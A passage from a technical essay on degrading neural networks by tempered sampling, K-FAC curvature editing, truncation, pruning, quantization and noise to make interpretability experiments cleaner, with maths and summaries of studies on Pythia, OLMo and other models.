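| nβ | Rise in loss if the LLC stays at 1,000 (nats) | Saving needed per unit of complexity (nats) | Copying circuit | Legal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.0069 | Lost | Lost |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00092 | Kept | Lost |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.00012 | Kept | Lost |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000014 | Kept | Kept |

The copying circuit disappears when nβ falls below about 3,200, and the legal phrases disappear when it falls below about 670,000. An experimenter studying the copying circuit wants a value between these two, where the circuit is still present and the interference is gone. Vaintrob expects every real circuit to have some temperature at which it stops being entangled with the rest of the network. If the circuit is still present at that temperature, experiments on it should give much cleaner results.

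The calculation is rough because it leaves out constants, which matter when the logarithm is only about 9, and treats circuits as independent parts that are either present or absent. The spring also changes the threshold, since in a quadratic direction the logarithm is closer to ln(1 + nβh/γ). With h = 1 and γ = 300, this is 3.5 instead of 9.2, which lowers the required saving by more than half.

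Vaintrob states the rule in a comment on his post, as a threshold on usefulness divided by description length. According to the comment, tempering removes every circuit for which this ratio is below 1/t, and there is no noise at t = 0 and nothing but noise at t = ∞. These statements conflict. As t approaches 0, a threshold of 1/t becomes infinitely high and would remove every circuit, and at t = ∞ it would remove none. If t is the temperature, the threshold has to be t itself. The derivation agrees: describing a circuit to the required precision takes about c ln(nβ) nats, so the condition for survival becomes

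$$\frac{\text{loss saved}}{\text{description length}} > \frac{1}{n\beta} = t$$

His end points are therefore right and the formula is inverted, unless he meant t as an inverse temperature, in which case he swapped the end points.

In this form, the rule applies to the efficiency figures used earlier for the repeated quotation and the capital of France. The invented quotation saved 40 nats over the whole training set for each nat stored, and the fact about Paris saved 71,000. The threshold t applies to the average loss per token, so for a training set of N tokens, a behaviour has to save N/(nβ) nats in total for each nat stored. With Pythia's 300 billion tokens and nβ = 10,000, that is 30 million nats, and both fall far short. To keep the fact about Paris and remove the quotation, the experimenter would need an nβ of between about 4 million and 7.5 billion. Even at the lower end, the noise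 would raise the average loss of a network with an LLC of 1,000 by only 0.0002 nats.

So any tempering strong enough to raise the loss noticeably should, in theory, erase almost every individual fact, including facts most people would call general knowledge. It may also erase the circuit for indirect objects, unless the model constantly uses that circuit's components for other work on ordinary text. The method is best suited to mechanisms that a model uses constantly. An experimenter could protect a rare circuit by adding many examples of its task to the data on which the sampler computes the loss, but the degradation would then depend on the hypothesis.

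### Why Watanabe's temperature is too low

The theory behind the LLC comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe, who also derived a standard temperature for estimating it. He sets β = 1/ln n, which makes the temperature (ln n)/n. Vaintrob rejects this temperature, the Watanabe scale mentioned earlier, for most interpretability work. It suits a statistical estimate because the result no longer depends on which examples are in the sample, but it is too low to degrade a network much.

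For a million examples, Watanabe's choice gives nβ = 72,000, and the loss of a network with an LLC of 1,000 rises by 0.014 nats. If each of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens counts as an example, nβ is about 11 billion, and the loss rises by less than 0.0001 nats even with an LLC of a million. By the survival rule, a behaviour then has to save only ln N, or 26, nats for each nat stored, so the quotation, which saves 40, would survive.

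Vaintrob writes that most LLC measurements use this temperature, but Chen and Murfet (2025) report in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that researchers studying transformers had moved to others because SGLD behaves better at them. Recent work on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights used nβ = 10, which would be Watanabe's temperature for a dataset of about 36 examples. At nβ = 10 the rise in loss is a tenth of the LLC estimate, so an estimate of 20 would mean that the samples' loss is 2 nats higher than the trained network's. Temperatures in the range Vaintrob wants are therefore already in use, though for a different purpose. Chen and Murfet add that hardly anyone had studied the effect of varying the temperature, and they credit Vaintrob with stressing that it could matter for interpretability.

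### Measurements on modular addition

Researchers understand the general method that small networks learn for addition modulo a prime p, so they can use these networks to test whether the LLC tracks complexity. Vaintrob cites his work with Panickssery as a case where the theory predicted real networks well. They estimated the LLC for networks of several sizes that had learned to add, and compared the results with those for networks trained on a random table of answers, which can only be memorised.

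For the networks that added, the estimate was close to 8p, about twice the smallest value that theory allows for this architecture, and it depended only weakly on network size. For the networks that memorised, the estimate was close to the number of memorised entries, 0.8p², at least up to p = 25. Beyond that, the networks were harder to train properly and the fit was worse.

Near p = 25, the general method has an LLC of about 200, and a lookup table that answers the same questions has one of about 500. To apply the survival rule, suppose both reduce the loss by the same amount. The general method then reduces it 2.5 times as much per unit of complexity. This ratio is p/10, so it would be about 11 for p = 113 if the pattern continued that far. This explains why the memorised sums disappeared first when Panickssery and Vaintrob added noise to such networks. It also shows how narrow the window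 can be, since a factor of 2.5 or even 11 is small compared with the factor of 125 between the two invented circuits in the table above.

They also found that networks trained on p = 53 contained between four and seven separate circuits for the same addition task, yet the networks' LLCs differed by only about 10%. Extra copies apparently add little to the complexity that the LLC measures, possibly because a low loss requires only a couple of working copies and the weights of the others are free to vary. If so, a tempered sample may contain fewer working copies than the target does, and the random noise will determine which ones.

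### Which patterns a temperature can resolve

In language, it is much harder to say which circuits exist and how complex they are, so Chen and Murfet start from the data. They arrange the probabilities of continuations after different contexts in a large table and split it mathematically into "modes", each of which links a group of contexts to a group of continuations. One mode in a large collection of text connects phrases such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with the word "to". Another predicts closing brackets. Every mode has a size. If two tokens occur only together, their mode's size is the square root of the pair's frequency, so a pair a hundred times rarer has a mode a tenth as large.

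Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions, removing all modes below some size from the data hardly changes an LLC estimate. This cutoff rises with temperature, so at high temperatures only coarse patterns affect the estimate. A hot sampler used to degrade a model therefore barely responds to rare patterns and does nothing to protect the weights behind them. The survival rule also predicts that rare patterns are lost first, but it divides frequency by complexity, whereas the theorem ranks patterns by frequency alone.

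The conditions are demanding. The network's gradients must already be nearly insensitive to the small modes, which is plausible for patterns the network has not learned but less so for rare ones it has. The proof also requires the spring to be stronger than the pull of the loss in every direction. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, no curvature may exceed 30. Chen and Murfet found no published curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a value of 150 for a small image classifier. Where the spring is this strong, the loss has little influence on how the noise is spread, so the theorem covers the cases in which tempered sampling differs least from unguided noise.

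### Susceptibilities

Related work uses the samples to find out what individual components do. *Structural Inference* measures how the loss associated with one attention head responds to a small change in the data. This adapts the idea of a susceptibility from physics, which measures how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field.

To measure it for a particular head and a particular token y after a text x, the researchers hold all other weights fixed and sample only those of the head. For every sample they record the average loss L and the loss on that one token, ℓ. The susceptibility is

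$$\chi = -\text{Cov}\big(L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big)$$

where Cov stands for the covariance over the samples. Suppose that a text has already mentioned "Zorvik Plen" and "Zorvik" comes up again. If the changes to the head that raise the average loss also tend to make "Plen" less likely, the head probably helps to predict it, and the susceptibility is negative once the head's average over many tokens has been subtracted. A positive value suggests that the head works against the prediction. No one has to change the data or retrain the network, because the samples around the trained weights contain the necessary information.

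The researchers measured susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, and looked for the main patterns in the results. In both layers, one pattern accounted for more than 95% of the variation. The known induction circuit appeared in the second, much weaker pattern. The susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in loss from ablating a head. They provide information that ablation does not, so researchers can't simply substitute them for ablation when checking an ablation result.

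Two studies from 2026 tested predictions by training new networks. Wang and Murfet used the induction pattern to decide which tokens should count more or less in training. The induction circuit formed sooner when the tokens linked to it were given more weight, and later or not at all when they were given less. In another experiment, small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was valid. Two algorithms solved all the training examples, one that checked the nesting and one that only counted brackets. The theory predicts that the algorithm with the lower LLC should be more common if both have the same loss. Wang and Murfet changed the training data to try to raise the LLC of one algorithm, and this shifted the share of networks that learned each. They note that this reasoning assumes ordinary training favours the same solutions as the Bayesian theory, which has some support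 but has not been proved.

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16-by-16 grids in which the occupied squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities indicated that the network would learn about such paths more effectively from grids with fewer occupied squares. Networks retrained on a larger share of sparse grids did learn faster, and those retrained on denser grids learned more slowly.

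These results are good evidence that samples around the trained weights reflect real mechanisms, but they don't show that a single sample at a higher temperature is a good degraded model. The studies average over many samples. Vaintrob recommends running an ablation or patching experiment on one sampled network, which none of the work described here does, although someone else may have.

### Sampling in practice

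The theory describes the distribution that SGLD would reach with infinitely small steps and unlimited time. With a finite step size, the variance in a quadratic direction is not 1/(nβh) but

$$\frac{1}{n\beta h\,(1 - \epsilon n\beta h/4)}$$

if the spring is again left out. With nβ = 10,000 and ε = 0.00001, the variance is a third too large in a direction with curvature 10, and at a curvature of 40 the run becomes unstable. Directions as steep as the 150 reported for the image classifier would require a step size below about 0.000003. The random choice of batches adds further noise, which grows with nβ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes that LLC estimates made with SGLD are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, even with unlimited data.

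Smaller steps slow movement along the flat directions, which matter most for the method. At the same settings, the weights take about 20,000 steps to spread as far as the theory predicts along a direction with curvature 0.001. A stronger spring reduces the number of steps, but only because it keeps the weights from moving as far. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), which studied very small networks, used 10,000 steps and adjusted the step size by hand for each group of solutions. When the steps were too large, some runs dropped into a different solution with a lower loss. A degraded model produced by such a run might have mechanisms that the target never had, and this could not be detected from its loss.

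Actual runs can be far from the theory. For the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, Chen and Murfet used 100 steps with a step size of 0.0001 or 0.00001. In a flat direction, where only the spring acts, the larger step size brings the variance to 95% of its final value and the smaller one to 26%. The loss has little effect in most directions, since at nβ = 10 and γ = 300 it outweighs the spring only where the curvature is above 30. These settings may be adequate for comparing LLC estimates, but a network taken from the end of such a run would be close to one with random noise added. The survival rule would not apply to it, because the run is too short to explore the weight settings in which inefficient circuits are missing.

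A researcher who wants the selective damage that Vaintrob describes therefore needs a weaker spring and a much longer run than LLC estimates usually use. The loss should have levelled off by the end, since a rising loss means the noise and the two pulls are not yet in balance. *From Global to Local* (2025) proposes LLC estimation as a benchmark of how well a sampler captures the shape of the loss around a solution. A sampler used for natural degradation needs to pass this benchmark, but one that passes could still leave the wrong circuits intact.

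The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. Chen and Murfet think this is unlikely for language models, because developers usually stop training them while the loss is still falling. Since SGLD includes training steps, a run at a low temperature may continue the training and end with a lower loss than the target's. They suggest that LLC estimates nevertheless look stable because the weights may be at a minimum for the patterns the network has learned, if not for the data as a whole.

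Different samples can have different circuits broken, so a researcher also needs several, especially if the network has redundant copies of a circuit. If each sample has a 50% chance of breaking a particular source of interference, five independent samples will all leave it intact only 3% of the time. Samples from the same run are not independent. With a step size of 0.00001 and γ = 300, two samples taken 100 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.86 in the flat directions. Separate runs with different random noise mostly avoid this problem if each is long enough to move well away from the trained weights where they all began.

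## Removing weights by curvature, size or precision

Tempered sampling moves the weights at random along flat directions, which takes a long run and produces a different network each time. A researcher can instead work out which parts of the weights matter least and delete them. The result is a single degraded model that anyone with the same weights, data and settings can reproduce.

Engineers have long removed weights or reduced their precision to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. Their methods differ in what they delete: directions with low curvature, directions in which a weight matrix barely amplifies its input, single weights that hardly affect a layer's output, or the last few digits of every weight. Most studies therefore measure which tasks the smaller network can still do. Fewer check whether it does them in the same way as the original, which interpretability researchers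 need to know.

### Ranking weight directions with K-FAC

In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire published *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The paper describes an edit that deletes flat directions from a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

Nobody can compute the exact curvature of a large network, because it involves every pair of weights. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights and therefore 1.6 quadrillion pairs. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces this huge table with two smaller ones, here of 16 million and 100 million entries. The edit works as follows:

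1. Run the network on about 20 million tokens of text. At each weight matrix W, record the activations a that come in and the gradient g, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in what comes out.
2. Average the products of these numbers to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].
3. Find the eigenvectors of both tables. Each eigenvector v_j of A is an input direction, and its eigenvalue μ_j is the average squared activation along it. Each eigenvector u_i of G is an output direction, and its eigenvalue λ_i is the average squared gradient along it.
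4. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for every pair of directions. The component for u_i and v_j responds to inputs along v_j and adds to the output along u_i, with strength C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j.
5. Rank the components by the product λ_iμ_j.
6. Keep the highest-ranked components until their products add up to a chosen share of the total, and set the other strengths to zero.

The product estimates curvature because of how a small change in C_ij affects the loss. Increasing C_ij by t changes the output by t(v_j·a) along u_i, and so changes the loss on that token by about t(v_j·a)(u_i·g). If the "correct" token is drawn at random from the network's own predictions, as K-FAC requires, the average square of this slope equals the curvature:

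$$h_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(v_j\cdot a)^2(u_i\cdot g)^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(v_j\cdot a)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i\cdot g)^2\big] = \mu_j\lambda_i$$

The approximation assumes that tokens with large activations don't also tend to have large gradients.

Suppose a matrix has input eigenvalues of 10 and 1 and gradient eigenvalues of 4 and 0.5. Their products give the curvatures of its four components: 40, 5, 4 and 0.5, a total of 49.5. The largest is more than 60% of the total, so a 60% threshold removes the other three components. A 95% threshold removes only the component with curvature 0.5. The threshold therefore controls how much the model is degraded, although the share of curvature kept can be much larger than the share of components kept.

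### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research seems to predict that this edit would spare memorised text. Several studies that Merullo and colleagues review found unusually *high* curvature around memorised examples. When a network has stored one exact passage, a small change to the weights involved can sharply increase its loss on that passage.

Averaging curvature over many examples resolves the contradiction. Suppose a network has memorised 10,000 passages, each with its own weight direction. Each direction has a curvature of 100 on its own passage and 0 on all the others, so its average is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar has a curvature of 1 on every passage, so its average is 1. A memorising direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the grammar direction on its own passage, but 100 times flatter when averaged over the whole dataset.

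Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of single examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but K-FAC's curvature estimates are never negative, so they can't cancel each other. Tempered sampling relies on the same dilution because it also responds only to the average loss.

Before deleting anything, the researchers checked whether the flat directions respond more strongly to memorised text. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. In image classifiers, stronger weight decay during training usually made this separation sharper, so the edit may be less selective in a network trained with little weight decay.

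### What the edit removed from a language model

To find memorised text, Merullo and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B the first 64 tokens of passages from its training data and kept the passages whose next 48 tokens it produced exactly. They tuned the edit on half of these passages and tested it on the other half. The best version kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers.

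The edit reduced exact recitation of the test passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 0.18 nats in loss. Recitation of famous historical quotations, which were not used in tuning, also fell, from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns from examples which weights to switch off, reduced recitation to 6.0% on the test passages but only to 60% on the quotations. Deleting flat directions therefore seems to weaken recitation in general.

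The edit probably doesn't erase the passages. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the average stretch that the edited model reproduced exactly grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely.

Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
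| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

This order mostly matches the idea that a degradation should remove narrow behaviours first. Among facts, the common kinds survived best. Accuracy on questions such as a country's largest city changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the names of company heads fell by 78%. (The ranking by frequency is approximate, since it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.)

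Mathematics fits less well, with accuracy on a set of school word problems falling from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word, arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums or part of a precise general method that ordinary text rarely requires. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate. Until someone establishes which it lost, the edit is a poor choice for testing claims about an arithmetic circuit.

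The figures for logical reasoning also cover selected tasks. In a larger set of difficult reasoning tests, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on evaluating true-or-false expressions but fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. It also fell from 70.8% to 62.4% on following directions on a map-like grid, which also involves counting steps.

Far more facts survived than the theory of tempered sampling would suggest. Under the survival rule in the previous section, a rise in loss of 0.1 nats should erase almost every individual fact, but here most remained after a rise of 0.18 nats. This is probably because the edit changed only three of the 32 feed-forward layers and no attention heads, so facts stored elsewhere were unaffected.

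The edited model computes exactly what the original does up to layer 23, which limits its use as a test bed. If a researcher suspects that a circuit in layers 5 to 10 is an artefact of other circuits nearby, repeating the experiment on the edited model would remove none of the interference, because those nearby circuits are all still present. To test an early circuit, the researcher would have to edit the early layers too, and choose layers by some criterion other than how well the edit suppresses recitation.

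### An image classifier that improved

Merullo and colleagues also trained a transformer with 86 million weights to classify photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The network can reproduce these labels only by memorising them. The unedited network gave the memorised wrong label to 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the true label to 10.5%. Editing the feed-forward blocks at the two ends of the network reduced the first figure to 3.5% and raised the second to 66.5%.

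Accuracy on unseen photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The paper elsewhere gives the starting accuracy as 68.7%, which would make the gain 3 points instead of nearly 5. A network trained entirely on correct labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to incorrect labels.

This network is worse than the target on its training data, where it now gets most of the memorised labels wrong, but better on new data. Similarly, when a network is trained on wrong labels, an early checkpoint can be more accurate than the finished network. The edited network shows most clearly that deleting flat directions can remove interference with a general mechanism, although artificial random labels are much easier to separate from general behaviour than a half-remembered fact is.

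### Deletion or random movement

Deleting a flat direction can have quite a different effect from sampling along it. Removing a component of strength C from a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about hC²/2. By this formula, deleting a component of strength 5 with curvature 0.01 raises the loss by 0.125 nats, while deleting one of strength 0.1 with curvature 1 raises it by 0.005 nats. K-FAC editing ranks components by curvature alone, so it deletes the large flat component first, even though this raises the loss 25 times as much.

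Tempered sampling isn't biased towards zero. If the trained strength is 5 and a typical sample moves the weights by 1 in that direction, the component survives in nearly every sample. If the trained strength is 0.1, sampling scrambles it completely, whereas deletion changes it by only 0.1. Sampling and deletion should therefore agree best when a flat component is about as large as the movement the temperature allows.

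Sampling also gives several networks at the same loss, while deletion gives only one per threshold. A researcher could get more networks from deletion by computing A and G from different collections of text, but these networks would probably share most of their damage.

Deletion takes far less computing than estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, report that one estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, made from four sampling runs of 100 steps each, took about 3.5 hours on a data-centre GPU. Some flat directions would need a single run of 20,000 steps, which would take about a week at the same speed. K-FAC editing estimates curvature from only about as much text as 300 of these steps process.

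### Low-rank truncation

Researchers can also rank directions without using data. A singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ, splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix scales an input along the pair's input direction. Low-rank truncation deletes the pairs with the smallest singular values.

This ranking ignores how large typical inputs are along each direction. Suppose typical inputs have a size of 0.01 along a direction that the matrix amplifies tenfold, and a size of 5 along a direction that it halves. The two directions contribute 0.1 and 2.5 to the output, but truncation deletes the direction that contributes 2.5 first.

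On OLMo-2 7B, truncation nevertheless did about as well as K-FAC editing. Merullo and colleagues report recitation of 3.0% on the test passages and 17.5% on the quotations after truncation, with perplexity rising to 22.49, slightly less than with K-FAC. One explanation they suggest is that a trained matrix is most sensitive where its inputs are largest, so the directions it amplifies strongly are also the ones commonly used. They didn't test this directly.

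In the other cases, choosing what to remove by curvature worked better. The truncated version of the 1-billion-weight model still reproduced 39.6% of the quotations, compared with 27.7% for the K-FAC version, at nearly equal perplexity. In the image classifier, truncation removed just as many memorised labels but raised accuracy on unseen photographs only to 67.8%. Two of the 20 sample texts from the truncated language models also had odd faults such as missing words, which the researchers did not see after K-FAC editing.

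### Pruning

Pruning sets individual weights to zero. The simplest version removes the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter if its input is large. SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods for large language models, run some text through the network and prune each layer so that its output changes as little as possible. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, while Wanda leaves them unchanged. This makes Wanda the safer choice for a degraded model, because the remaining weights all come from the target.

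Which abilities does pruning remove first? Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared recalling facts with using information in the prompt. They pruned models from the OPT, LLaMA and Pythia families, with up to 33 billion weights, and reported how many weights they could remove before average accuracy on a task fell by more than 5% of its original value. For the OPT and LLaMA models, the limits were:

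| Task | Share of weights removed at the limit |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with the relevant text supplied | 50–60% |
| Answering from a text that contradicts the facts | 70% |
| Learning a rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

In the last task, each example was a list of four whole numbers with a label, and the model had to label a new list. Knowledge of the world doesn't help with this task. Jin and colleagues also tested longer lists, to check that the model hadn't succeeded only because the task was easy, and found the same robustness.

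The comparison is convincing because both abilities belong to the same pruned network, which has one overall loss. At 50% sparsity, for instance, the network has lost a noticeable share of its facts but still learns rules from the prompt almost as well as before. Jin and colleagues suggest that storing facts takes parameters in proportion to the number of facts, while a small set of parameters may handle many kinds of learning from examples. In the 2025 K-FAC results, recall from memory also suffered much more than answering from supplied text.

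Pruning sometimes helped. One pruned OPT model with 30 billion weights improved by 9.7% at answering from texts that contradict the facts. Pruning may have weakened the stored facts that compete with the text. If so, this is the selective damage that Vaintrob hopes for. An experimenter could check by patching the components that retrieve the stored fact and measuring whether their effect shrinks along with the error rate.

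Pruning also has uneven effects within a single task. Jin and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues' 2019 and 2020 work on image classifiers as evidence that pruning may especially harm under-represented categories of examples. Average accuracy can hide this harm, just as average loss can hide the removal of a rare circuit.

The effect of pruning also depends on which layers are pruned. In a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered factual recall by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights did. The two kinds of layer seemed equally important for learning rules from examples. A researcher who wants to study an attention circuit in a model with fewer stored facts could therefore prune only the feed-forward layers, which leaves the circuit's heads unchanged.

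### Pruning around a single input

*SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) prunes networks to make them easier to interpret. Many neurons in an image classifier respond to several unrelated things, which makes explanations of a single decision hard to read. SPADE takes the image whose classification is to be explained, adds cropped, recoloured or partly masked copies, and prunes each layer while keeping its output on these images as close as possible to its original output. A researcher then applies an ordinary interpretability method to the pruned network.

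To test this on decisions whose cause they already knew, they trained a classifier with hidden triggers. Pasting a heart emoji onto a picture of a fox, for example, made the network call it a goose. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that determined the answer, so a good one should highlight the emoji. Pruning the network before drawing the maps reduced the average error across ten saliency methods from 8.99% to 3.45%. In a separate test, people who saw visualisations of a neuron identified the region that influenced the network 69.8% of the time with pruning and 56.7% without it.

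These results come close to a direct test of Vaintrob's argument. The researchers knew the right answer for the original network, and they got closer to it by interpreting a pruned copy than by interpreting the original. But SPADE prunes the network separately for each image, so the degradation is not "natural" in his sense. The researchers also chose how much to prune each layer based on which settings gave the most accurate explanations, although they then checked these settings on different triggers and on ordinary images. Each pruned network is faithful to the original on one image and its near copies, so it can't show how general a mechanism is. A saliency map is also a much simpler claim about a network than a circuit is.

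### Quantization

Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, a 4-bit weight can take 16, and a 2-bit weight can take 4. Most methods quantize a trained network without retraining it, and round the weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, asked whether a 2-bit model is just a worse version of a 4-bit one. They tested factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models with prompts such as "The capital of France is". Of 7,777 facts that the original Llama model recalled, the 4-bit version missed 2,116, or 27%. The 4-bit versions of the other three models missed about 12%. The right answer usually remained among the top few candidates at 4 bits, but at 2 bits it typically ranked in the thousands, and the model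 produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

They then examined how the models arrived at these answers, using only facts that the 4-bit version had missed. For each prompt, they patched activations from the original model into the quantized one. In the 4-bit version, patching an early layer at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability of the right answer considerably, so the later layers could evidently still use a clean signal. Patching hardly changed that probability in the 2-bit version.

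Ablation supported the same conclusion. Setting activations to zero in the 4-bit version did the most damage at the same tokens and layers as in the original, but in the 2-bit version the damage had no clear pattern. Zhou and colleagues also listed the feed-forward neurons that were most active at the end of the subject's name in each version. The 4-bit version's list largely matched the original's. Of all the neurons on either the 2-bit version's list or the original's, only about a tenth were on both.

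Repair worked in only one case. When the researchers stored Llama's first two layers with 8 bits instead of 4, the model recovered 68% of the missed facts. Rounding only those two layers to 2 bits, with all others at full precision, made the model lose 58% of the facts that the 4-bit version still knew. Zhou and colleagues stress that the number of bits doesn't determine the kind of failure by itself, so a better rounding method might keep a 2-bit model's computation intact.

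For factual recall, a 4-bit model keeps the original's mechanisms, as a degraded model should. A 2-bit model made by standard methods does not, so a circuit found in it could be a product of the damage. The 4-bit model's fidelity is also a drawback, because careful rounding slightly blurs every circuit without removing any. If interference from neighbouring circuits makes an ablation give a false result in the original, the ablation will probably give the same false result in a 4-bit copy.

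*Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) gives some evidence that rounding is at least slightly selective. At 4 bits, recall fell more for kinds of facts that a model had recalled less well before rounding, and it fell more in smaller models than in larger ones of the same family. The neurons that had contributed most to the right answers weakened particularly in the last layers. At 8 bits, recall was about as good as in the original models.

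Measurements of individual neurons can be less stable than the overall computation. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found almost no change in the number of dead neurons, meaning those whose activation stays near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The number of "salient" neurons, those that contribute heavily to the model's predictions, changed more. It fell from 513 to 142 in the first layer of Mistral-7B, but rose from 966 to 1,104 over three layers of the much smaller Phi-2.

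Part of this may come from the counting method. A neuron counted as salient if its score was more than 80% of the highest score in its layer, so a change in the strongest neuron's score can change whether many others qualify. Researchers who repeat this count on a degraded model should set the threshold on the target model first and keep it, or compare the full list of scores.

### Compressibility and the learning coefficient

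In theory, the number of bits that a network needs depends on its local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, because the region around the trained weights in which the loss rises by less than ε has a volume of roughly ε^λ. Rounding places the weights on a grid. With d weights and a spacing of s, every cell of the grid has a volume of s^d. For a cell to be no larger than the region, s^d can be at most ε^λ, so the number of bits per weight has to be about

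$$\log_2\frac{1}{s} = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If ε is small, a network with twice the LLC should therefore need twice as many bits per weight for the same tolerance. However, the argument compares only volumes, and a long, thin region can have a large volume but still be too narrow in its steep directions to contain a cell. Practical rounding may therefore need many more bits than the formula gives.

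Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, this number grew almost linearly with the LLC estimate, which explained at least 98% of the variation within the fitted range.

The fit is impressive but less conclusive than it looks. Both quantities also rise with training time, and the curves look much the same when the number of steps replaces the LLC. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits. Their LLC estimates used settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 300) at which the spring outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below 10. The results are compatible with the theory, but another measure that grows during training might have fitted just as well.

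Other ways of shrinking the models gave less clear results. With low-rank truncation, checkpoints with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, except late in the training of the 6.9-billion-weight model, where the tolerance levelled off. The researchers also removed attention heads at random and retrained each network for 1,000 steps, but the resulting curves were still too uneven to compare with the LLC. The retrained networks would also be doubtful as degraded models, because the remaining heads can learn to do something new.

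Rounding several checkpoints to the same number of bits damages the later ones more, since they are harder to compress. It is better to choose each network's precision separately so that the resulting losses match. The number of allowed values need not be a power of two, so precision can be adjusted more finely than the usual choice between 4 and 2 bits suggests. Urdshals and colleagues used no Pythia checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable there.

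### Unguided noise

Adding random noise of the same size to every weight takes no measurement of curvature at all and, as the previous section noted, raises the loss mostly through the steep directions. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average rise in loss is about

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{extra loss}] = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k h_k$$

where h_k is the curvature in direction k. Take a network with one steep direction of curvature 100 and 10,000 flat ones of curvature 0.001. Noise with σ = 0.03 raises the loss by 0.05 nats, and 91% of this comes from the steep direction. Tempered sampling with the same rise in loss moves the weights by only about 0.0003 in the steep direction, roughly a hundredth as far, and by about 0.1 in each flat one, more than three times as far.

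If general behaviours depend on weight directions in which the loss rises steeply, unguided noise should damage them first and leave much memorised detail in place. Such noise would then be a poor way to degrade a model for Vaintrob's purposes. This prediction follows from a quadratic approximation, and a direct test would need to compare recitation with a general behaviour, such as copying repeated patterns, as σ increases. Urdshals and colleagues added Gaussian noise to Pythia checkpoints but measured only the loss.

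When the noise was proportional to each weight, checkpoints with a higher LLC generally tolerated less of it. When the noise had the same absolute size everywhere, no simple pattern appeared, probably because the weights change in size during training. The same σ can be a large disturbance at one checkpoint and a small one at another, so it is hard to use absolute noise to set a consistent level of disturbance across a training run.

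Noise added to activations has a similar weakness. Noise that is equally strong in every direction also pushes activations in directions they rarely take, and later layers may respond in ways that never occur on real text. If the noise is redrawn for every input, there is no fixed degraded network whose circuit a researcher could map. Scaling the noise to the covariance of the activations, the matrix A from K-FAC, would avoid some of the unnatural inputs to later layers, but it would disturb the commonly used directions most.

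### What each method spares

The table compares the methods on three questions. Most entries rest on one or two studies, which damaged different models by different amounts. The entries for unguided noise rest only on theory.

| Method | What goes first | What stays | Does the result resemble the target's own computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC editing | Recitation, then arithmetic and rare facts | Most logical reasoning, use of supplied text | Probably: the remaining components are the target's own, but the published edit changes only a few layers |
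| Low-rank truncation | Recitation, occasionally words in ordinary sentences | Most general language ability | Probably in part, though some faults are new |
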